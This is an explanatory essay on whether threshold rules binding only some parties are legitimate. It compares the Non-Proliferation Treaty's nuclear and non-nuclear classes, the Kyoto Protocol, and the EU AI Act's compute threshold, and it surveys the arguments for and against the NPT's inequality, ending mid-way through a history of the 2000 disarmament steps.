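# Are rules that bind only some states or developers legitimate? The objection from nuclear non-proliferation to AI thresholds

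## Threshold rules, and what it means to call one illegitimate

A threshold rule is a provision of a law or treaty that gives parties different duties (differential obligations) depending on which side of a stated line they fall. The line can be a date, a list or a quantity. Few people object to most such rules, such as one that lets a company with ten employees file simpler accounts than a company with ten thousand. Objections start when the parties are states, which all claim the same legal standing, or when the line appears to suit whoever drew it.

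The best-known case is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968. Five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 joined with their arsenals, while every other party promised not to acquire any. Critics have called this discriminatory since the treaty was being negotiated. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate agreement of 1997, set binding emission targets for industrialised countries alone. In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, which places extra safety duties on companies whose most powerful AI models exceed a threshold defined largely by an amount of computation.

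### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and any other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. As Hamidi (2019) points out in *Law as discursive resource*, only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet the definition. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea withdrew in 2003, so four states with nuclear weapons fit neither class comfortably. Hamidi explains that the definition is based on the facts at one historical moment. Sorting states by what they possess today would require a different test.

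Seven provisions in the text that the United Nations publishes carry most of the later argument:

- Article I: each nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them.
- Article II: each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them.
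- Article III: each non-nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.
- Article IV: all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II, and they undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge for it.
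- Article VI: every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty of general disarmament.
- Article IX(3): this is where the 1967 date appears.
- Article X: a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the parties were to decide after twenty-five years how long the treaty should last.

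The nuclear-weapon states also have duties under the treaty. Article I binds only them, and Article VI binds every party. But a state can comply fully with Article I without giving up a single warhead, and Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. Non-nuclear-weapon states, by contrast, must accept safeguards, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes what these involve in practice. A state declares the amount and location of all its nuclear material, and inspectors regularly visit the declared sites to take measurements, check the layout of buildings and keep the material under surveillance. They also follow up tips from national intelligence agencies about sites that a state may have hidden. A non-nuclear-weapon state with a nuclear power industry must therefore accept a permanent foreign presence in its plants, in addition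 to promising not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### Who carries the burden

The NPT's main prohibition applies to states below its threshold, those that had not tested a bomb by the end of 1966. Kyoto and the AI Act instead burden the parties above theirs.

Article 3 of the Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1997) limits the emissions of the parties in Annex I, a list of industrialised countries attached to the earlier climate convention, and Article 10 rules out any new commitments for the rest. The convention's secretariat justified the heavier burden in the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* by pointing to more than 150 years of industrial activity in developed countries. Under the AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models (the companies that develop them and put them on the European market) have some duties, such as having a copyright policy. Providers above the threshold must also assess and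 reduce the wider risks of their models.

Who complains about a threshold rule, and what would satisfy them, depends on whether the rule forbids something or imposes a duty. A state forbidden to have what its neighbour has can ask for the same permission, or for its neighbour to disarm. A country or company that bears costs its competitors escape will ask for the duty to be extended to those below the threshold or abolished. Both complain of discrimination, but the remedies they seek have almost nothing in common.

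### Closed and open classes

A class is closed if the rule fixes its membership permanently, and open if parties enter or leave it as their own conduct or size changes.

The nuclear-weapon states form a closed class. A state had to explode a device before 1967 to qualify, so India could join the NPT only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, bound by Articles II and III. Read literally, the definition would also keep a state in the class after it dismantled its whole arsenal, because it would still have exploded a device before the cutoff. The parties could amend the definition, but Article VIII requires a majority of all parties that includes every nuclear-weapon state and every member of the IAEA's Board of Governors. The division will not expire either, because in 1995 the parties used their power under Article X to extend the treaty indefinitely.

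The class of countries burdened by the Kyoto Protocol falls between closed and open. It is a list, and a country whose emissions overtook those of a listed country did not join automatically. But Article 1(7) allows Annex I to be amended and lets countries volunteer by formal notice, so membership could change if governments chose to change it.

### Compute and capability thresholds

The AI Act's class is open, but explaining how requires a few technical terms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Computers usually use this format to store numbers with a fractional part. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.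 A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as skill at helping with weapons or cyberattacks, above which those duties apply.

The European legislators combined the two. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so falls into the stricter class, if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as the best models improve. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. Ten thousand processors, each performing a thousand trillion operations per second, would need just under twelve days to reach that figure.

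Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, and a recital of the Act, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes it as one of the relevant approximations. A stand-in can be over-inclusive, catching cases that lack the danger the rule aims at, or under-inclusive, missing cases that have it. The Act provides a way to correct each error. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that it will, and may argue in the same notice that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end once it informs the provider, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute line but has equivalent capabilities or impact. The provider of a designated model may ask for reassessment after six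 months if it has new reasons.

So a company enters the class by training a large enough model and can stay out by training smaller ones. The computation used to train an existing model cannot be reduced, so the model can fall below the threshold only if the threshold rises. Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. The Commission acknowledged in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that only a handful of companies then developed models in the stricter class, but said this could change.

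The AI Act governs companies, but thresholds of either type could also appear in agreements between states. Baker imagines a few leading countries agreeing that an independent auditor must approve any training run above some high compute threshold before it starts. They would revise the threshold as better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous models with less compute. Baker also gives an example of a capability threshold, under which training stops if a model reaches a set score on an objective test of cyberattack skill.

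### Four charges

Critics of threshold rules often don't distinguish between calling a rule unlawful, unfair, ineffective and illegitimate. Each charge needs its own evidence, and any one can be true while the others are false.

To call a rule unlawful is to claim that it conflicts with some higher law, or that its makers lacked the legal power to adopt it. For rules that bind states, the higher principle is usually sovereign equality, which means that states have equal legal standing whatever their size or power. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter makes the sovereign equality of members the organization's first principle, but it does not settle whether equal standing also requires equal duties. A state that accepts a heavier duty by treaty can be seen either as exercising its equal standing or as giving part of it away. Some complaints that sound like claims of unlawfulness are about how states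 behave under a rule. For example, someone who accuses the nuclear-weapon states of breaching Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is relying on the treaty's validity.

A rule is unfair if it distributes costs and benefits unequally without a good enough reason. A lawful treaty that every party has ratified may still be unfair, since governments sometimes sign bad bargains. A rule is ineffective if it doesn't achieve its purpose. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) observe in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that people judging an environmental agreement care both whether it reduces air pollution and whether it distributes the costs fairly. A rule can have only one of these faults. An unequal nuclear treaty might keep the number of nuclear powers small, and a compute threshold that treats every company alike might still miss a dangerous model.

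### The right to rule

The charge of illegitimacy concerns authority. Buchanan and Keohane, a philosopher and a political scientist, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy when it actually has the right to rule, which includes issuing rules and attaching penalties to breaking them or benefits to keeping them. It has sociological legitimacy when people widely believe that it has this right. An institution can have either kind without the other. Speeches, votes and surveys can show what governments believe about the NPT, but judging whether those beliefs are correct requires moral argument. Buchanan and Keohane note that people who dispute the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization are typically arguing about whether it has the right to rule, not about what anyone believes.

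They write about institutions, including the climate regime built around the Kyoto Protocol. Calling a single rule illegitimate, then, means claiming that the people who made and administer it lack the right to impose it on the parties it binds.

On their account, the right to rule has two parts. The institution's officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. The people subject to the rules must also have "content-independent" moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, meaning reasons that hold whatever they think of a particular rule. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule she finds pointless. Similarly, a government that accepts the NPT's authority has some reason to stay unarmed even when its generals conclude that a bomb would make the country safer. A government that stays unarmed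 only because it fears sanctions has no such reason, and may stop complying when the threat weakens.

Legitimacy in this sense requires less than full justice. Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for separating the two standards. First, states and citizens disagree deeply about what justice requires, so if each supported only institutions it considered fully just, they could rarely agree on one. Second, even if everybody agreed about justice, refusing to support imperfect institutions would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice requires institutions that work. Legitimacy is still a moral standard, and an institution does not meet it merely by making everyone better off than they would be without it.

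A person can therefore call the NPT unfair and legitimate without contradiction. Buchanan and Keohane hold that critics of a legitimate but flawed institution should try to reform it, which under the NPT could mean pressing for disarmament under Article VI or for an amendment under Article VIII. A government that judged the treaty illegitimate would owe it no deference. Its remaining reasons to comply would be the treaty's benefits to it, such as keeping its neighbours unarmed, which it would have to weigh against the freedom to leave under Article X.

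## The case that the nuclear treaty is unjust discrimination

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended the decision in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), he asked why an Indian bomb should be dangerous if the bombs of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council increased security. Western governments kept their weapons because they believed in deterrence, so he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He would accept either disarmament by every state or equal security for every state.

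Critics of the NPT make five complaints, and Singh's article contains a version of most of them. They say that the 1967 cutoff is arbitrary, that the treaty breaches sovereign equality, that its main drafters exempted themselves, that inspection and enforcement fall on one class of states, and that governments apply the rules selectively. A government can hold one of these views without the others. The complaints call for different remedies, and addressing one can make another worse, as happened when the United States and other suppliers opened nuclear trade with India in 2008.

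### India at the Geneva negotiations

Indian diplomats were already making this case while the treaty was a draft. The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which met in Geneva from 1962 to 1969, negotiated much of the text. Hamidi traces the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to India's delegate there, V.C. Trivedi, who used it more narrowly than Singh did thirty years later. Trivedi said that countries with only civilian nuclear programmes could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" that held back their economies. He was defending access to civilian technology and, if he meant this literally, was willing to tolerate a treaty that let only some states have nuclear weapons.

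Other delegates shared the worry. Ethiopia's representative objected to a draft that covered "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which both superpowers were then testing for construction work. Article V of the final treaty promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of such explosions but does not let them carry out their own.

The word "apartheid" had particular force for India's audience. In 1955, Asian and African governments meeting in Bandung, Indonesia, had issued a communiqué that condemned racial discrimination and called for a ban on nuclear weapons. Hamidi argues that Indian diplomats chose the word deliberately because it linked the two causes.

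India was also afraid of China, which had attacked it in 1962 and exploded a nuclear device in 1964. According to Singh, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri then began to look into an underground nuclear explosion, and his successor, Indira Gandhi, sought international guarantees of India's security without success. In Geneva, India pressed for a disarmament timetable but did not get one. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. Kataruka recounts in *Dissecting the Arbitrariness in The Non-Proliferation Treaty* that India was among the 21 states that abstained and that it refused to sign.

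### An arbitrary date

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. If it had done so in 1966, it would have met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. Critics of the cutoff date argue that a rule about who may keep nuclear weapons should depend on something that affects how dangerous it is for a state to have them. Testing in 1966 rather than 1974 does not make a government more careful. If they are right, the classification is arbitrary, and the natural remedy is to admit every state that has exploded a device. Singh claimed this status for India, writing that being a nuclear-weapon state was an "objective reality" and not something for others to grant.

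One reply is that a treaty with two classes needs a cutoff somewhere, and that a future date would have invited a rush of tests before it arrived. This explains why the negotiators chose a past date but not why the division should be permanent, which was Singh's strongest objection. He argued that until 1995 India could live with the capability it had shown in 1974 without openly building an arsenal, because nobody had formally legitimised the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states. In his view, the treaty's indefinite extension that year legitimised them and left India no alternative. His reading is open to dispute, since the extension also prolonged the duty to negotiate disarmament under Article VI.

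Singh also objected to a clause in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Negotiators had added it late, and it prevented the treaty from entering into force unless India and 43 other countries joined. He called it coercive and complained that China, which he accused of supplying nuclear technology to Pakistan, had insisted on it.

Pakistan tested nuclear devices two weeks after India's tests of 11 and 13 May 1998. Recognising both countries as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty would have answered the complaint about its cutoff date. It would also have shown every other government that a successful test earns recognition, while states that had kept their promise not to test would still have lacked that status.

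### Sovereign equality

The complaint about sovereign equality is that states have an equal right to security and self-defence, including the possession of weapons, but the NPT lets five of them keep the most powerful weapon and denies it to the rest. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, accepts that this appears to violate a fundamental principle of the international system. She adds that states can tolerate this as long as it has a principled basis, which she takes to be the promise of disarmament.

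Kataruka, an Indian advocate, argues that signing the NPT would compromise India's inherent right of self-defence, which is recognised in Article 51 of the UN Charter. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours. Kataruka concludes that as long as even one state has nuclear weapons, every UN member has a right to prepare for nuclear war, including by having nuclear weapons itself.

That conclusion does not follow from Article 51 alone. The treaty took no right away from India, which never signed it, and the states that did sign chose to limit themselves. A right of self-defence also does not include a right to every kind of weapon. Singh pointed out with approval that India is an original party to the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons, which impose the same ban on every party. India's conduct therefore suggests a more modest principle, that equal states may give up a weapon together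 but should not have to give it up while others keep it.

*The Road to Prohibition* (Egeland, 2017) describes this inequality as having three levels. The five nuclear-weapon states are at the top. Allies such as the non-nuclear members of NATO are in the middle. They have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's, and some host American warheads. The non-aligned states, most of them poorer and formerly colonies, are at the bottom because they gave up nuclear weapons and had no nuclear-armed protector. Trivedi had objected in Geneva to a world with these same three categories.

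Singh described a similar division in 1998, with nuclear protection stretching from Vancouver to Vladivostok and also covering the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, leaving out only Africa and southern Asia. He called this difference in protection "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". In 2013, Tannenwald listed the unequal distribution of deterrence first among four grievances of non-nuclear states.

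Admitting India to the class of nuclear-weapon states would not help most countries at the bottom of this hierarchy, such as Nigeria, which an Indian arsenal does not protect. These countries need a remedy that applies to all states. In July 2017, 122 states adopted one version, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every party. All the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies boycotted the negotiations.

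### Authors who exempted themselves

People who write a rule and exempt themselves from its main burden have little reason to weigh that burden properly. Critics accuse the United States and the Soviet Union of writing the nuclear treaty this way. The two were permanent co-chairs of the Geneva committee, and Egeland notes that negotiations could not start without their consent. They came to support a treaty only after China's test in 1964, when they feared a wave of new nuclear powers and wanted to freeze the status quo. Hamidi reports that the draft the United States presented in August 1965 contained no commitment to disarm. The American delegate said that neither the treaty nor disarmament measures should wait for the other. Non-aligned states then pushed for what became Article VI.

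If the complaint is sound, the remedy is for the states that wrote the prohibition to follow it themselves by disarming. Allowing more states to have nuclear weapons would only exempt more governments from it.

But states without nuclear weapons helped shape the treaty, which was not simply imposed on them. Ireland began the diplomatic process at the United Nations in 1958, when the superpowers were reluctant. Hamidi's study of the Geneva transcripts finds that states without the bomb did much to create the category they ended up in. Poland's delegate discussed a "non-nuclear club" and denied that membership was discriminatory. Brazil and Sweden called themselves "non-nuclear powers", as if abstaining were itself a source of influence. India, Brazil and Egypt linked the status to non-alignment, the refusal of many newly independent countries to join either side in the Cold War.

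On Hamidi's account, the treaty sorted states by whether they had nuclear weapons and also helped to create two identities, "nuclear" and "non-nuclear", each with its own interests. The non-nuclear states wanted their identity to carry dignity, but by organising around it they also strengthened the hierarchy between the two groups. States outside the treaty could then present the pursuit of a bomb as resistance to that hierarchy. Hamidi does not claim that this caused any state to seek one.

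This evidence weakens the claim that two superpowers forced the division on everyone else, but it does not show that the others accepted a permanent exemption for the nuclear powers. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told the Senate in February 1966 that non-nuclear states were surprisingly less interested in security guarantees than in a clear demonstration that the nuclear powers were disarming.

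Egeland explains such demands as "struggles for recognition". Recognising a state, in this sense, means treating it as what it claims to be, and the non-aligned states claimed to be sovereign equals. Egeland argues that the theory requires only that diplomats act as though states had feelings that could be hurt. He uses it to explain why governments keep creating new disarmament forums, documents and procedures even though no nuclear warhead has ever been dismantled as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. He finds three bursts of this activity, in 1975–1978, 1991–1999 and 2013–2017, and links each to a crisis in the legitimacy of the nuclear order.

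New institutions gave non-nuclear states a place to resist their lower status, at least symbolically. They also calmed each crisis, and so helped to stabilise the inequality that had provoked it. Egeland thinks the 2017 prohibition treaty may break this cycle because it rejects the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states altogether. Security can still matter in his account, since a government's low position in the hierarchy may affect how it sees its security interests.

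### Inspection, enforcement and the right to enrich

Tannenwald's remaining three grievances concern how governments run the treaty. One is that enforcement exists only for non-proliferation. The Security Council can act against a state that breaks its promise not to acquire weapons, but no institution monitors disarmament. Non-nuclear states regularly propose one, but the nuclear powers firmly reject these proposals.

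Safeguards also burden states unequally. They are compulsory only for non-nuclear-weapon states, which bear some of the economic cost and risk exposing commercial secrets. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections voluntarily, and inspectors visit only a tiny fraction of their sites. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, applies the same verification procedures to every party.

On this argument, parties who rely on one another's promises should submit to comparable checks, so all states should be inspected equally. But identical inspections would achieve little by themselves, because inspectors look for material that a state has diverted to weapons, and nuclear-weapon states are allowed to have weapons. Tannenwald accepts that safeguards in those states are mainly symbolic and serve to encourage others to accept them. A closer equivalent would be to inspect how far each of the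 five nuclear-weapon states had carried out its duty to disarm, but the treaty sets no schedule or target for inspectors to check.

Her last grievance is about uranium enrichment, the process that raises the proportion of the isotope needed for a chain reaction. The same plants can enrich uranium for power stations or, by enriching it further, for bombs. Article IV guarantees a right to peaceful nuclear technology without mentioning enrichment, and governments disagree about whether the right includes it. Many arms-control specialists want non-nuclear states to give up enrichment and buy fuel from multilateral fuel banks, reserves that would supply them if commercial sales failed. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would never enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which can yield plutonium for weapons. Supporters of non-proliferation called the agreement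 a "gold standard".

To many non-nuclear states, an international fuel bank looked like a request to give up fuel production after they had already given up nuclear weapons. When the IAEA approved a fuel bank in December 2010, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Soltanieh, called it "nuclear apartheid", saying it would infringe on states' own fuel production. Trivedi had made a similar complaint about civilian technology in the 1960s. Iran had an obvious interest in objecting because it was enriching uranium against the wishes of the Security Council. Argentina had less of an interest, but its president, Cristina Kirchner, announced that the country would reopen a closed enrichment plant and reclaim a right she said it should never have renounced.

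South Korea, a close American ally, raised a similar objection. It wanted the United States to lift a ban on enrichment and reprocessing so that it could sell nuclear fuel services abroad. The two governments could not settle the matter, so in April 2013 they postponed the deadline for a new agreement. South Korean leaders asked why Japan, another ally without nuclear weapons, could enrich and reprocess. Hahm Chaibong, who headed a policy institute in Seoul, called the refusal "just unfair".

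Enrichment brings a state closer to a bomb even if the state keeps all its promises, so a rule against new plants would reduce a real danger. But equal treatment would require the same rule for countries that already enrich, such as Japan, Germany and Brazil, and the proposals Tannenwald describes leave those countries' plants in place.

### The exception for India

Critics who complain of selective application accept the treaty's two classes of states. They start from the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, and conclude that powerful governments excuse their friends. They want one standard for all states in the same class, and one standard for all states outside the treaty. Their main example since 2008 has been India.

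For about thirty years the United States had refused nuclear trade with countries outside the NPT. In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to make an exception for India. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put all the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. In return it could buy nuclear fuel and technology. Tannenwald attributes much of Washington's interest to its desire for a larger market for the American nuclear industry and closer strategic ties with India. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, supported the deal, which would bring more facilities under his agency's inspection.

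The deal also needed the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate controls on nuclear exports. Governments had founded the group mainly in response to India's 1974 test. In September 2008 the group exempted India from its guidelines, and the United States and India concluded their agreement that year. India kept its existing weapons and remained free to build more in its military facilities.

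India's leaders saw this as correcting an old injustice. In their view, the NPT had denied India the security and civilian nuclear trade that the great powers enjoyed, and those powers had never carried out the general disarmament that might have justified the denial. Tannenwald sees some justification for that position, given how dismissively the nuclear powers had sometimes treated India's disarmament proposals. The 1967 date stayed in the treaty, however, and Hamidi reports that India, which had sought recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, settled for being called a "responsible" nuclear state.

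Non-nuclear parties saw the deal differently, because they had given up weapons and opened all their facilities in exchange for access to civilian technology. India now had that access while keeping its weapons and closing its military sites to inspectors. Tannenwald argues that the deal replaced the principle that proliferation is bad with the idea that some proliferation is acceptable, depending on who does it. Pakistan, which also had weapons and stood outside the treaty, asked for the same exception and did not receive it. It then blocked negotiations on a treaty to stop the production of material for bombs, saying that the "discriminatory waiver" for India would widen the gap between the two countries' stockpiles.

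Both reactions follow from the complaints already described. The waiver eased the complaint about the arbitrary date by giving India, a latecomer, part of what the five have. It worsened the complaint about treating like cases differently, because Pakistan stayed excluded and parties that had kept their promises gained nothing. The suppliers could have reduced this second problem by setting general criteria that any state outside the treaty might meet, but they made an exception for India alone.

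### Israel and Iran

Arab governments complained about selective treatment long before the waiver. Egypt had joined the NPT while Israel stayed outside it. In 1995 Egypt helped persuade other Arab and non-aligned states to accept the treaty's indefinite extension, on the understanding that the parties would work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. A conference on the subject was due in 2012 but did not take place. Hisham Badr, an Egyptian ambassador, said that countries in the region felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

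Critics usually compare the treatment of Iran with that of Israel. Shampa Biswas, an international relations scholar, told Jadaliyya in an interview about her book *Nuclear Desire* (2014) that commentators routinely call Iran a rogue state but rarely use the term for Israel, which, unlike Iran, has a nuclear arsenal. The complaint was still current when the treaty's eleventh review conference opened in New York in April 2026. Fourie (2026) objected in *Nuclear Hypocrisy*, an opinion article for a South African news site, that speakers grouped Iran with North Korea, which has tested nuclear bombs. She wrote that the United States had recently attacked Iran, one of the treaty's most heavily inspected parties, while Israel escaped formal censure.

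Fourie's claim that Iran signed and complied is harder to defend. Tannenwald notes that enrichment for peaceful purposes did not in itself break the treaty, but that Iran's violations of its safeguards agreement were grounds for condemning it. Unlike Israel, Iran was also legally bound by its promise under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of all its nuclear material.

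That difference can explain why inspectors report more about Iran, but it does little to address Egypt's grievance. Egypt made the same promise as Iran and kept it, while its neighbor Israel has nuclear weapons and never made that promise. If legal duties fall only on states that join, and outsiders face no comparable pressure, a government may reasonably conclude that staying out was the better choice. Egypt has called for Israel to join the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons, and to open its facilities to the IAEA.

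### The charge of bad faith

Some conservative critics of arms control dismiss these complaints as a cynical excuse for states that want dangerous capabilities. India's record partly supports them. A critic writing in Himal Southasian argued that the nuclear threat to India had decreased before the 1998 tests, that India's own doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent", and that fighting "nuclear apartheid" was not the real reason for testing. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* traced the decision to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a public desire for international recognition. Pakistan has cited nuclear apartheid while seeking recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. China and France both opposed a non-proliferation treaty before they had the bomb, and the treaty later placed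 both in the favoured class.

Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after the tests, took the grievance more seriously. In a chapter on the Brookings (2016) website, he wrote that India's decision to test reflected long-festering differences over the rules. Security, status and resentment may all have played a part, and Singh appeals to all three in his article.

A government's argument can be sound whatever its motives, and many of the treaty's critics do not stand to gain a bomb. ElBaradei, whose job was to inspect nuclear facilities, said that the regime lacked "a sense of fairness and equity". Brazil told a preparatory meeting for a review conference that success should mean reducing the treaty's basic asymmetry. The 122 states that adopted the prohibition treaty in 2017 chose a ban that would apply to themselves as well as to the five nuclear-weapon states,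 so a government that secretly wanted a bomb would gain little from it. Egeland allows that some states might support disarmament only because they do not expect it to happen, but that would be an odd explanation for most of the 122.

Biswas wants to abolish nuclear weapons and regards the nuclear order as deeply unequal, but she objects to the phrase "nuclear apartheid" for a different reason. In a 2001 article that Hamidi quotes, she argued that people who use the phrase claim "democratic entitlements" for sovereign states while ignoring the "fundamentally undemocratic character of nuclear weapons". South African apartheid classified and oppressed people, whereas "nuclear apartheid" refers to the unequal treatment of governments. If a government gains equality by acquiring a bomb, its own population may be worse off.

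In *Nuclear Desire*, Biswas describes harms that a comparison between states leaves out. Companies exploit workers in uranium mines, and communities near test sites have lived with the effects of more than two thousand test explosions. Weapons programmes also use vast resources, and Biswas has argued that the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean bombs did little for the poor in those countries. She opposes an Iranian bomb on similar grounds, because she thinks it would hurt Iranians more than it would endanger world peace. Recognising more nuclear-weapon states would make governments more equal but add to these harms, so on her view it is the wrong remedy even for a country with a genuine grievance.

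## The case for inequality as a temporary bargain

Many defenders of the NPT concede that it treats states unequally, but argue that the disadvantaged states agreed to this, received something in return, and expected the inequality to end. In Tannenwald's account, non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the bomb, and in return the five nuclear-weapon states undertook to pursue disarmament under Article VI and to share peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV. Diplomats call this the "grand bargain". In October 2023 Malaysia's representative complained that considerations of strategic stability kept delaying the bargain, according to the United Nations' *Entrenched Belief in Nuclear Deterrence as Defence Keeps Fear of Annihilation Alive*.

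Technical help compensates a state for its promise to forgo nuclear weapons, but it could continue indefinitely without reducing the inequality between states. Some of it was also available before the treaty, since the IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" initiative and had existed for eleven years when states concluded the NPT. Help with a power reactor also does not explain why France may have nuclear weapons when Nigeria may not. Only disarmament would remove the inequality, so the argument depends mainly on Article VI.

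### A regime meant to change the nuclear order

A regime is the set of rules, institutions and shared expectations that govern a subject, and Tannenwald distinguishes two kinds. A transformation regime aims to change the existing order, in this case by moving from five permitted nuclear arsenals to none, while a status quo regime manages that order. She reports that non-nuclear states believe they joined a transformation regime and that it now preserves the status quo for the benefit of the nuclear powers.

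Under her condition for legitimacy, the end of the inequality "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". Similarly, investors might accept that a company's founders hold extra votes for ten years, but feel cheated if the founders kept those votes indefinitely.

Tannenwald defines legitimacy as a widely held belief that people ought to obey a rule, which Buchanan and Keohane call sociological legitimacy. Her reasoning also has a normative version, in which defenders of a temporary inequality must explain why equality has to wait, while defenders of a permanent one must explain why some states should always have less.

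A government can scrap surplus weapons while planning to keep the rest, so falling warhead numbers are not enough to tell which kind of regime the NPT is. Tannenwald therefore looks for other signs that the nuclear powers do not intend to keep their weapons for ever, such as ratifying the test ban, no longer modernising their arsenals, promising not to use nuclear weapons first and giving them a smaller role in defence plans.

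### Permanence in exchange for promises

Article X left a majority of the parties to decide, after twenty-five years, how long the treaty should last. They could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, which gave non-nuclear states some leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), by the political scientists Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, lists ways those states could have used that leverage in 1995: renewing the treaty for a limited period, letting it expire, or threatening to abandon non-proliferation unless serious disarmament began. Instead, the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote.

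Non-nuclear states received two main things in exchange. One was a document, "Principles and Objectives", which called for a test-ban treaty by 1996, talks on ending production of bomb material, and steady reductions in nuclear weapons. Tannenwald notes that it made eliminating the weapons the stated goal for the first time, rather than just negotiating in good faith. The other was a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and for every state in the region to join the NPT. Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Kuwait and Lebanon had refused to accept a permanent treaty unless Israel joined. Without the resolution, Tannenwald writes, Arab states would not have let the extension pass without a vote.

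In 1995, the non-nuclear states made their promise permanent, while the nuclear powers promised future action. A defender of the bargain can see this as a renewal on better terms, but there would be no later renewal at which anyone could check whether the nuclear powers had acted. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, and the United States, Russia and China are among the countries holding it up. Craig and Ruzicka quote the political scientist Richard Betts, who concluded a few years after the conference that the NPT had become "a simple demand to the nuclear weapons have-nots to remain so".

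### How much Article VI requires

Article VI commits the parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards nuclear disarmament. *Debating Disarmament*, a 2007 article by Christopher Ford, then an American diplomat responsible for non-proliferation, defends a narrow reading of this commitment, under which a nuclear-weapon state complies if it sincerely seeks an agreement, even if the talks fail.

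The text gives this reading some support. Article III gives a non-nuclear-weapon state eighteen months from the start of negotiations to bring its safeguards agreement into force, so the drafters could have set a deadline in Article VI too. They did not, although India and others had asked for one. The preamble also refers to easing international tension to make disarmament easier, which lets a government argue that the world must become safer before it disarms.

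The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, took a broader view in July 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The judges split on that question but agreed unanimously that states must both pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. They described this as a duty to achieve a precise result through negotiation in good faith.

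The opinion is the strongest legal authority for the bargain view, but it was advisory and so bound nobody, the General Assembly had not asked about Article VI, and the judges set no deadline. The Court has also never decided whether a particular state is in breach. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear devices, brought cases in 2014 against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only those against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, and in 2016 the Court dismissed them because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight on the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

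Even the narrow reading imposes some obligation, since a government that refuses all talks, or enters them intending them to fail, is not acting in good faith.

### Thirteen steps, and what became of them

At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals as one of thirteen practical steps. Under other steps, the United States and Russia were to carry out START II, an agreement to cut their long-range weapons, and preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. By mid-2002 the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia had renounced START II.

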